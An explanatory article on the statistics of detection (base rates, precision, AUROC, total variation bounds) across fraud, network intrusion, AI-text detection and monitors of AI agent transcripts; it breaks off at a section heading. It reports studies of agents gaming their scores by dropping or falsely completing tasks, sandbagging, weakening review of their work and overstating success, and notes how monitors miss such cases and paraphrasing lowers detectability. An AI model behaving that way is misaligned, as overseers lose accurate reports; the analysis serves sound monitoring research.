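# Detecting machine-made or misaligned behavior when legitimate behavior varies widely

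## What a detector does and what makes legitimate behavior varied

A detector is a procedure for finding a few cases of one kind, called the target, among many others. Banks use detectors to find fraud in card payments, network administrators use them to find intrusions in traffic, and universities use them to find text in essays that a language model wrote. More recently, AI companies have begun to use them on the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, editing files and calling other software. All cases other than the target are benign, and the benign distribution is the full range of legitimate cases together with how often each one occurs.

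Much of the difficulty of detection comes from the range of legitimate behavior. If every honest cardholder spent about €40 a week at the same supermarket, nearly any theft would stand out. But honest cardholders also buy plane tickets at midnight and pay a roofer €9,000 once in twenty years, and some thefts look just like these purchases.

### One payment, from features to review

Suppose someone pays €600 for a camera at an online shop at two in the morning. The bank's detector reduces the payment to features, which are numbers representing details such as the amount, the hour and the terminal. In the system that *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes, a model then scores every payment for risk, and the system raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. An investigator checks each flagged payment and labels it fraud or genuine,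 and part of the system trains on these new labels.

The threshold is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. If the threshold is 0.5 and the camera purchase scores 0.7, the bank's staff get an alert. A daily quota of alerts also sets a threshold, but one that changes from day to day. On a day with many odd purchases, the camera purchase might not score high enough to be flagged.

Banks usually stack several such checks. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* lists five layers. The payment terminal and a set of blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the bank authorizes the payment. Scoring rules and a trained model follow in near real time and can block the card to prevent further fraud. Investigators are the last layer and the only one that needs people, so their time limits how many alarms the other layers can usefully raise.

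With AI agents, the case is usually a transcript, which records an agent's actions, messages and (where available) written reasoning during one task. The detector is then called a monitor, and it is often a second language model that reads the transcript and returns a suspicion score.

### Counting the errors

In this example, 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, so the base rate, the share of all cases that are targets, is 1 percent. The table gives invented but plausible results for one detector at three thresholds.

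| Alarm at a score of | Frauds flagged (of 100) | Genuine payments flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.5 or more | 80 | 198 | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.3 or more | 95 | 990 | 95% | 10% | 9% |

The detection rate is the share of targets that raise an alarm, which is 80 of 100 in the middle row. Some researchers report its complement, the miss rate, here 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, 198 of 9,900. Precision is the share of alarms that are targets, 80 of 278. The detection and false-alarm rates each describe one class of payment, but precision combines both classes, so it depends on the base rate as well as the detector.

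Lowering the threshold can only add alarms. Because the scores of frauds and genuine payments overlap, the new alarms include both. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 15 more frauds but also flags 792 more honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs of a missed fraud and a review. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that many organizations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, although this takes more of their analysts' time.

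To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random target case scores higher than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The payments above form 990,000 pairs of one fraudulent and one genuine payment. The fraudulent payment scores higher in about 96 percent of them, counting pairs in the same score band as half, so the AUROC is about 0.96. Even with this high AUROC, seven in ten alarms at the middle threshold are false.

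Real monitors can perform similarly. *MALT* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, is a set of 10,919 agent transcripts. On the manually reviewed transcripts, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the constraints of its task, and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they caught 80 to 90 percent of cases. METR considers this useful where staff have time to review some false alarms, but well short of what is needed where very few are tolerable.

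The same trade-off appears when people change a monitor's instructions but not its threshold. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave a small language model 60 transcripts of an agent that sometimes gamed its score and sometimes made honest mistakes. With one prompt, the monitor caught 4 of 14 attempts at gaming and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 of the 14 but flagged 20 of the 35, roughly the effect of lowering the threshold. Replacing the monitor with a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a different effect. It caught 9 attempts and flagged only one honest failure, and the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.80 on the same prompt and inputs. Because there were only 14 attempts to find, the 95 percent interval around that 0.80 is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

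The pattern also appears, more loosely, across different models. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehavior. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but some models did better than others on both.

### Three tasks that share the name "detection"

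A detector can look for known bad patterns, called signatures in network security. NIST gives the example of an email attachment named "freepics.exe", which marks a known piece of malware. Matching signatures is simple and works very well on known threats, but an attacker can evade this one by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Kezendirane's experiment included this type of check on an agent that had to reconcile a list of orders. Two written rules covered two known ways of inflating the score: dropping unfinished orders from the list and marking orders complete without evidence. The rules caught all 14 attempts, with one false alarm among the 35 honest failures. Neither rule covered a third trick, padding the list with extra orders that were easy to finish.

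Classification uses labelled examples of benign and bad behavior to fit a boundary between the two. It tolerates variations that would defeat an exact match, but what it can detect depends on the examples. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on code tasks that involved safety violations, and its miss rate on further cases of that type fell from 59 percent to zero, with 3 percent false alarms. The same model missed 86 percent of cases where code exploited loopholes in the task, a type its training examples did not include.

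Anomaly detection builds a model of normal behavior and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of the target and can expose an attack that nobody has seen before. In NIST's example, the model, or profile, might record that web traffic takes up 13 percent of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and a much larger share would raise an alarm. The *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) points out that an alarm shows only that an observation deviates from normal traffic, and that such an outlier (a case that is improbable under the model) may be harmless. For example, a large file transfer for monthly maintenance will look like an outlier if the profile comes from two weeks in which no maintenance took place.

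The term "misuse detection" is used inconsistently. The *Survey* uses it for methods that learn attacks and normality as labelled classes. Other writers use it for signatures, and NIST avoids it because it suggests that only signatures can find misuse. Some methods also combine approaches. *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) argues for starting from a description of normal data, so that the detector can handle unknown events, and then using any available labels to refine it. Variation in legitimate behavior affects all of these methods, but it affects anomaly detection most, because anomaly detection relies entirely on a description of normal behavior.

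### Four senses of "varied"

Legitimate behavior may consist of many subgroups. A network carries video calls and nightly backups, cardholders buy groceries and flights, and people write sonnets and lease agreements. Coding agents also do varied work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. About 18 percent of the developers' prompts asked for help in understanding existing code, 13 percent concerned version control, and new code and debugging accounted for 12 percent each. Almost a third fitted no specific category. Agents wrote 55 percent of the committed code on average, but few sessions were close to that average. The human wrote all the committed code in a quarter of sessions, and the agent wrote more than 99 percent of it in 41 percent of sessions, a practice known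 as vibe coding.

Behavior can also vary widely within a single group, which is a separate difficulty because knowing the group does not narrow expectations much. One family's supermarket bills can run from €3 to €300, and the same web server may send ten times as much data at noon as at dawn. Thirty pupils will answer the same essay question in thirty styles. Two competent agents fixing the same bug may change one line or reorganize the whole file.

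In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. For example, a few downloads can account for most of a network's traffic, a cardholder who usually spends little might buy a car, and a respected novelist might write a three-page sentence. In the SWE-chat data on coding agents, the median turn, the stretch an agent works before it stops, lasted about 20 seconds. Nine turns in ten ended within 90 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Under a bell curve with the same median and a 90th percentile of 90 seconds, that one-in-a-thousand turn would last about three minutes.

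Finally, legitimate behavior changes over time. Networks gain new applications, slang changes, and shoppers change their habits. Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of SWE-chat sessions to more than 50 percent within eight months. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), which examined Belgian card payments from March to May 2015, explains that the rule a detector learned from old payments no longer fits the new ones. Banks often find out only when errors rise.

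Behavior can also change only in the tail of a distribution. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers all interactive use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, a broader population than SWE-chat, and reports a median turn of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median and nearly every other percentile below the 99th barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Someone who checked only typical sessions for drift would have missed this increase.

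### Misaligned behavior and honest failure

The target of an agent monitor is harder to define than fraud, which has a legal definition, and researchers set its boundaries differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts as misalignment any breakdown that leads a developer to correct the agent or push back. It reports 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions. In 38 percent of these episodes the agent violated an explicit constraint, and in 23 percent it misreported its own work. But the count also includes an agent that interpreted "pagination" as a request for infinite scrolling, which most people would call a misunderstanding.

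In the narrower and more usual sense, misaligned behavior is conduct that pursues something the user or developer did not want. An honest failure is a task the agent got wrong without trying to deceive anyone or game its score. The two can produce identical results. Kezendirane scripted three episodes in which an agent had six orders to reconcile, got three right and received a perfect score. In one, the agent tried all six and made mistakes in three. In another, it did three and marked all six complete. In the last, it did three and removed the rest from the list. Kezendirane then undid the suspect step in each final state and recomputed the score, which fell to one half in the two manipulated episodes and stayed perfect in the honest one. This procedure establishes what the agent did, but not whether it took a shortcut deliberately or out of confusion.

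*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the Docent team at the research organization Transluce, includes the distinction in its monitor's instructions. A false statement does not count as severe if the agent had some basis for believing it, such as a misread test log, and little harm followed. This exception does not cover invented test results. By this standard, 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission, and 1.8 percent contained a severe case of overstating success. In the same collection, developers pushed back after roughly 46 percent of their prompts. Prompts and sessions are different units, but most of the difference between these figures comes from the definition of the target, so choosing a definition also sets the base rate that the monitor has to work with.

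## Base rates: how rare targets turn most alarms false

Suppose the payment detector described above keeps its middle threshold and still flags 80 percent of frauds and 2 percent of genuine payments, but fraud becomes ten times rarer. Of 100,000 payments, 100 are now fraudulent. The detector flags 80 of these along with 1,998 genuine payments, so its precision drops from 29 percent to just under 4 percent.

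### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let p be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Among N cases there are pN targets, and these produce pDN real alarms. The other (1 − p)N cases are benign and produce (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a target into the probability of a target given an alarm. It is simpler in terms of odds:

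odds that an alarm is real = p/(1 − p) × D/F

The last factor, D/F, is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, or how many times more likely an alarm is for a target than for a benign case. For the payment detector it is 80/2, or 40. An alarm therefore turns odds of 1 to 99 into 40 to 99, and odds of 1 to 999 into 40 to 999. Catching every fraud would raise the ratio only to 50, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent would raise it to 400.

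### Axelsson's intrusion example

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to computer security, starting with a medical example. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is correct for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 sick and 9,999 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

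Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Its machines write a million audit records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each. These are estimates, though the figure of ten comes from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in logs. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

Even if the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, precision is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about two thirds. A million records make 100,000 events of ten records each, so on an average day the security officer gets two real alarms and one false one. If the detector catches a more realistic 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, precision falls to 58 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, there are 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones,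 so precision is about 2 percent. McHugh (2000) points out in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the US defense research agency DARPA had set 0.1 percent as the goal for the detectors it funded.

In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published test results. All the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. At the worst rates in the comparison, about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A few other detectors came close to the requirement, including the best performer in DARPA's 1998 evaluation. Axelsson suspected that the DARPA figures were too favorable because the organizers added new attacks to the final test but no new kinds of background traffic, so the detectors never had to deal with unfamiliar legitimate activity.

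### A million agent sessions

The same calculation applies to a company that monitors a million sessions of AI agents. Suppose its monitor catches 90 percent of bad sessions and flags 5 percent of good ones, roughly the rates METR measured for its best monitors. The table shows the results for two base rates and the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent.

| Bad sessions | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
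|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 2 in 100 | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 2 in 100 | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |

A base rate of 2 percent is close to the share of coding sessions in which the Docent team found an agent severely overstating its success. The lower rate might fit deliberate sabotage, though nobody has a good estimate of how common that is. At the lower rate, catching every bad session would add only ten real alarms to the 49,995 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 good sessions.

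### What counts as one case

All of these figures depend on the unit of counting, so a goal of 0.1 percent means little unless the unit is specified. McHugh argues that the right unit is whatever body of data the detector uses for each decision. That is the packet for a detector that inspects network packets one at a time, and the session for one that follows a whole connection.

Axelsson's critics argued that a real system can first discard traffic that could not contain an attack, so it makes far fewer difficult decisions and can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate. McHugh partly accepts this. In McHugh's example, a detector makes a million decisions, catches all 20 intrusions and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If a filter could first remove 99 percent of the benign cases without error, only about 10 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise from 2 to 67 percent. But 10 false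 alarms in the original million is a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same rate Axelsson required, so the filter is a way to meet that requirement and does not remove it.

Larger units have a different problem, because a long session gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a detector that checks each call an AI agent makes for leaks. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of benign calls, 59 percent of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69 percent if the flags had been independent, but they tended to cluster in the same episodes. A company that halts an episode at the first flag would therefore have to base its threshold on the false-alarm rate per episode.

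Counting users instead of sessions does not necessarily help either. Suppose 50,000 people run the million agent sessions, 20 each, and the 100 bad sessions come from 100 different people. The base rate per user is 0.2 percent, 20 times the rate per session. But if the company investigates anyone with at least one flagged session, and false alarms are independent, it will investigate 64 percent of its honest users, and precision will rise only from 0.18 to 0.3 percent.

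The choice of unit also affects comparisons between detectors. Gu, Fogla and colleagues note in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability* that the same data have different base rates when counted in packets and in flows (groups of related packets). They recommend comparing detectors on the same unit, for instance by counting a flow as malicious if any packet in it is. Some units, such as packets and a program's system calls, cannot be converted to each other.

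### The cost of misses and false alarms

Low precision is tolerable if false alarms are cheap or misses are very expensive. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, turn this into a rule. Let C be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If someone responds to every alarm and to nothing else, the expected cost per case, in units of one false alarm, is

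(1 − p)F + C × p(1 − D)

The best threshold minimizes this sum. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if it adds fewer than C false alarms for each additional target caught. In the payment example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 flagged about 53 more genuine payments for each additional fraud caught. That change is worthwhile if missing a fraud is more than 53 times as bad as flagging a genuine payment.

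By the same rule, responding to an alarm is better than ignoring it if precision is above 1/(1 + C), where a miss is C times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 500 times as harmful, the break-even precision is 0.2 percent. The agent monitor's precision at the lower base rate is slightly too low, at 0.18 percent, or 555 false alarms for every real one. If a miss were 1,000 times as harmful, the company should respond to every alarm. If it were more than about 95,000 times as harmful, the company should also review the sessions without an alarm, because about 1 in 95,000 of those is bad.

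Ulvila and Gaffney applied the rule to a detector like one in the 1998 DARPA evaluation, where 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were intrusion attempts. They set C at 500. At its strictest setting, the detector catches 60 percent of intrusions with a false-alarm rate of 0.002 percent. It catches 26 intrusions, misses 17 and raises 13 false alarms, so about two thirds of its alarms are real. The setting with the lowest total cost catches 72 percent with a false-alarm rate of 0.015 percent, or 31 caught, 12 missed and 99 false alarms. Only a quarter of its alarms are real, but its total cost is 29 percent lower than that of the strictest setting, which has the highest precision.

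C is hard to estimate. Gu and colleagues object that organizations often have to guess the costs of security failures, which makes the result subjective. They propose measuring how much of the uncertainty about whether a case is an intrusion disappears once the detector's output is known. In one of their examples, 1 case in 100,000 is an intrusion. One detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent and misses 1 percent of intrusions, while a second has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent but misses 30 percent. The second has higher precision, 0.7 percent against 0.5 percent, but their measure ranks the first higher. Under the cost rule, the first is the right choice only if a miss costs more than about 345 times as much as a false alarm. A measure that leaves out costs still trades one error against the other, so it cannot replace a judgment about which matters more. Gu and colleagues suggest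 adding weights where the costs are clear, such as for a military site that fears misses or a company with one overloaded operator.

The rule also assumes that whoever responds to an alarm finds out the truth. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how well people do this. It asked volunteers at a US university to judge 50 alarms, each raised because someone had logged in to an account from two distant cities within a short time. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The two groups recognized similar shares of the real alarms, with medians of 83 and 86 percent. But the group with more false alarms took 40 percent longer, and the median share of its escalated alarms that were real was 33 percent, compared with 80 percent in the other group.

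Bayes' rule explains much of that drop. If reviewers in the 86 percent group had made errors at the same rates as those in the 50 percent group, their precision would have been roughly 30 to 40 percent. A human reviewer is also a detector, so the base rate among the cases they review affects their precision in the same way. The experiment lasted only an hour, so it could not test Axelsson's worry that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will eventually ignore all alarms. The experimenters mention earlier work on phishing emails in which people became worse at spotting attacks, but only when 99 percent of the messages were harmless.

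The number of alarms alone can make a monitor impractical. The group with more false alarms averaged 21 seconds per alarm. At that speed, the agent monitor's 50,085 alarms would take about 300 hours to review, and reading an agent's transcript usually takes much longer than checking two logins. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, reviewing the alarms at the same speed would take less than seven hours. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle. That keeps the workload manageable, but the number of missed targets then depends on the staffing budget.

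Some responses to an alarm need no reviewer. If an alarm only makes a language model reconsider a step in its reasoning, a false one may do little harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates that such alarms could be wrong more than 70 percent of the time and still improve accuracy overall. That figure is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the monitor locates the faulty step exactly. Suspending a customer's account by mistake does much more harm, so in that case it may be better to wait.

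### Acting at once or waiting

When targets are rare, acting on every alarm can do more harm than waiting for further signals. Suppose each of the million agent sessions belongs to a different user, 1 in 10,000 is bad, and the company suspends every user the monitor flags. It suspends 90 bad users and 49,995 honest ones. If it suspends only flagged users whose next session is also flagged, it suspends 81 bad users and about 2,500 honest ones.

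Waiting for a second alarm spares about 47,500 honest users, but it gives 90 bad users another session, and nine of them avoid suspension. Waiting does less harm overall if the extra harm from those 90 users averages less than about 530 times the harm of suspending one honest user. This assumes that bad users misbehave again and that false alarms are independent from one session to the next. If some honest users trigger the monitor every time because their work is unusual, a second alarm adds little information about them.

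*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a security officer should wait after a signal before acting. The best policy weighs present costs against future ones and is difficult to use in practice, so the paper also derives a simpler, "myopic" policy. In simulations, this did better than several common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. A follow-up, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), also let the officer change the detector's settings and reported a significant further reduction in cost. These results come from mathematical models, and the best waiting time on a real network would depend on how quickly an intruder does damage.

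### Why benchmarks hide the problem

Many benchmarks contain about as many bad cases as good ones, so researchers have enough of each to measure error rates. On such a benchmark, the agent monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or 95 percent. Its precision is 0.18 percent when 1 session in 10,000 is bad.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in AI agents' records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In *Structural Baselines*, agents failed in 144 of the 165 test runs, so precision was 97 to 99 percent. For one version of the detector, expected precision would be 25 percent if 5 percent of runs failed and 6 percent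 if 1 percent did.

Reporting the AUROC does not solve this, because it does not depend on the base rate. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable AUROC of 0.88. At its chosen threshold, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one if 2 percent of sessions were attacks. If 0.1 percent were attacks, only 0.4 percent of its alarms would be true.

A benchmark can even rank detectors in the wrong order. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. The ensemble looked better on the benchmark, but its false-alarm rate was more than nine times as high. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, precision would be 57 percent for the single detector and 13 percent for the ensemble.

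*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, offers one remedy. It measures detection and false-alarm rates on the benchmark, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate precision for a realistic base rate. This requires an accurate false-alarm rate, but small benchmarks cannot measure very low ones. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. To show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.009 percent, a company would need about 33,000 benign sessions with no false alarms. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 benign sessions, so its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent. With 1 attack in 10,000 sessions, its precision could be as low as about 2 percent.

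The benign test cases also have to resemble those in actual use. The detector with an AUROC of 0.88 flagged 12 percent of ordinary benign sessions but 39 percent of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. If 2 percent of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 12 percent with only ordinary benign sessions and 4 percent with only hard ones.

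## Overlap: the limit on any detector

Some benign cases raise alarms only because the detector is poor, and a better one would not flag them. Other benign cases could equally well have come from the target class. If an honest student and a language model would both write the same paragraph, no detector can determine from the text alone which of them wrote it. The extent of this overlap between benign and target cases limits the accuracy of every detector, and anyone who knew the two distributions could calculate the limit. Most recent work on this limit concerns text from language models, but the mathematics also applies to intrusions, fraud and agent transcripts.

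### The best possible detector

Suppose essays come in three kinds, and a teacher knows how common each kind is among students and among language models.

| Kind of essay | Share of human essays | Share of machine essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulaic | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Ordinary | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Eccentric | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

A teacher who accepts a false-alarm rate of 10 percent should flag all the formulaic essays and no others. This catches half of the machine essays. Flagging a quarter of the ordinary essays instead would produce as many false alarms but catch only 10 percent of the machine essays.

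The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, extends this reasoning to any two distributions. Let h(x) be the probability of case x under the benign distribution (h for human) and m(x) its probability under the target distribution (m for machine). The lemma concerns the rule

raise an alarm if m(x)/h(x) > k

where k is the threshold that gives the rule a false-alarm rate of F. No other detector with a false-alarm rate of F or less has a higher detection rate. If many cases have a ratio of exactly k, the rule may have to flag a random share of them.

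The proof starts from the fact that flagging case x adds h(x) to false alarms and m(x) to detections. For a fixed total of false alarms, flagging the cases with the highest m(x)/h(x) therefore gives the most detections. Replacing any of them with other cases that add the same total of false alarms cannot increase detections.

The likelihood ratio also limits precision. An alarm multiplies the odds of a target by D/F, which cannot exceed the highest likelihood ratio of any single case, 5 in the table. If 1 essay in 100 comes from a machine, precision cannot exceed 5/104, or 4.8 percent, at any threshold. Real detectors of machine text do worse than the lemma allows because nobody knows h(x) and m(x) for actual essays, so a detector has to estimate the ratio or use a substitute.

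### How total variation limits detection

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. An alarm is an event. It has probability D under the target distribution and F under the benign one, so

D ≤ F + TV

In the essay example, the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is "the essay is formulaic", so TV is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The smaller of the two shares in each row is 10, 40 and 10 percent, so the distributions overlap by 60 percent, which also gives a TV of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

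Catching 90 percent of targets at a 1 percent false-alarm rate therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a university looking for plagiarism might well want those rates. No detector could achieve them if human and machine essays overlapped by more than 11 percent.

A TV of 0.89 may not be enough for 90 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms. For two bell curves of equal spread, it gives only 81 percent detection, and reaching 90 percent takes a TV of 0.93. In the essay example, the inequality would allow 41 percent detection at 1 percent false alarms, but the best rule flags a tenth of the formulaic essays at random and catches only 5 percent of machine essays. A detector can also catch some cases with no false alarms even when TV is low. If a tenth of machine essays contained a leftover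 chatbot message that no student would write, and the rest were indistinguishable from students' work, TV would be only 0.1, but a detector could catch that tenth without flagging any student's essay.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) states the limit as an average error rate. If an essay is equally likely to be written by a human or a machine, the lowest possible rate is (1 − TV)/2, or 30 percent in the example. The rate can be zero only if no text could come from both sources.

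TV depends on what the detector observes. In Kezendirane's scripted episodes, a monitor that saw only the scores could not have told honest mistakes from manipulation, but the full transcripts differed. Similarly, a detector that reads only a finished essay can't gather more evidence, but Schnell points out that a teacher can get new evidence, with its own TV, by questioning the student, and can choose questions that increase that TV.

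### Why detection might fail as models improve

Sadasivan and colleagues turned the inequality into a limit on the AUROC. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. The curve cannot rise above F + TV or above 1. This rules out a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

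An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.55, and with a TV of 0.2 no detector can exceed an AUROC of 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues also show that the bound is tight by constructing, for a given human distribution, a machine distribution for which a detector reaches it. In that machine distribution, the share of texts that no human would write equals the TV.

They then argue that TV shrinks as language models get better at imitating human text, so that even the best detector eventually does little better than guessing. They prove the bound but assume the shrinking, which they support with two experiments. In one, they trained small networks of different sizes on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or parts of words) whose true distribution they knew, and the larger networks came closer to it. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2,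 an early OpenAI language model. There are too many possible passages to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated TV fell as the models grew, for every sequence length they tried.

This is limited evidence about current systems. Sorting words into five groups can only hide differences, so the full texts may differ more than the estimates suggest. Developers also trained GPT-2 only to predict web text. They train chat models further to give useful answers, which does not necessarily make the models write more like a typical person. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) describes detection as "a transient phenomenon" because it assumes that training aims to make model text converge with human text. That assumption may hold for a model built to imitate, but an assistant that helps weak writers could be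 useful because it writes differently from them.

People can also change TV deliberately. Running machine text through a paraphrasing model may lower TV by bringing the text closer to human writing. A developer can raise TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices.

TV can also be high without making detection practical. Language models choose words using a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. With a limited set of seeds, a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible passages, and a human would almost never write one of them. TV is then close to 1, but checking whether the model could produce a given passage would take too much computation to be practical. Sadasivan and colleagues define a version of TV that counts only detectors that run in a reasonable time. With this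 version, the bound for a truly random model still holds, apart from a negligible correction.

### The reply: collect more text

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the inequality but object that a detector often has more than one text to work with. A social network, for example, can examine hundreds of posts from an account it suspects is a bot. If the posts are all drawn independently from the same distribution, either human or machine, the TV between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, as long as the two distributions differ at all.

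Their proof uses a simple detector. Let δ be the TV for one text. By definition, there is some event, such as the use of a certain phrase, whose probability is δ higher for machine text. The detector counts how many of the n texts show this event and sets its threshold halfway between the counts expected from a human and a machine. The chance of each type of error is then at most exp(−nδ²/2), which gives

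TV for n texts ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2)

The number of texts needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it.

For example, suppose a detector scores each text. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and machine scores follow the same curve with a mean of 0.2. For one text, TV is 0.08, and the best detector catches 1.7 percent of machine texts at 1 percent false alarms. Averaging the scores of 400 texts reduces the spread to 0.05, which puts the means four spreads apart. TV rises to 0.95, and the detection rate at 1 percent false alarms rises to 95 percent. The simple counting method needs nearly 1,200 texts to guarantee the same TV because it records only whether one event occurred in each text.

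In the reply, Chakraborty and colleagues overstate one detail when they say that the likelihood-ratio detector reaches the upper bound on the AUROC for any two distributions. In general, it reaches D = F + TV at only one threshold, which guarantees an AUROC of at least 1/2 + TV/2 but not the full bound. Their main conclusion still holds, because both this guaranteed value and the upper bound approach 1 as TV approaches 1.

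The two groups' theorems are compatible, as Schnell also concludes. Sadasivan and colleagues hold the amount of evidence fixed and let the distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues hold the distributions fixed and add evidence. The groups disagree about whether a detector can get enough independent texts in practice.

Sadasivan and colleagues answer that sentences in the same document are often correlated, and that a teacher cannot ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) accept much of this in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey that shares several authors with the reply. They agree that a detector could only guess if a class's essays closely followed the machine distribution and no more samples were available. But they suggest that a teacher could require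 longer essays, or give the assignment to a language model many times to learn what its answers look like.

In the reply's experiment on additional samples, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a simple classifier on pairs of passages instead of single ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. They treated the passages in each pair as independent samples from the human or machine class and did not test repeated texts from one author. Two essays by the same student are not independent samples from the human class, because they share that student's vocabulary, habits and education.

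### When every author has a different baseline

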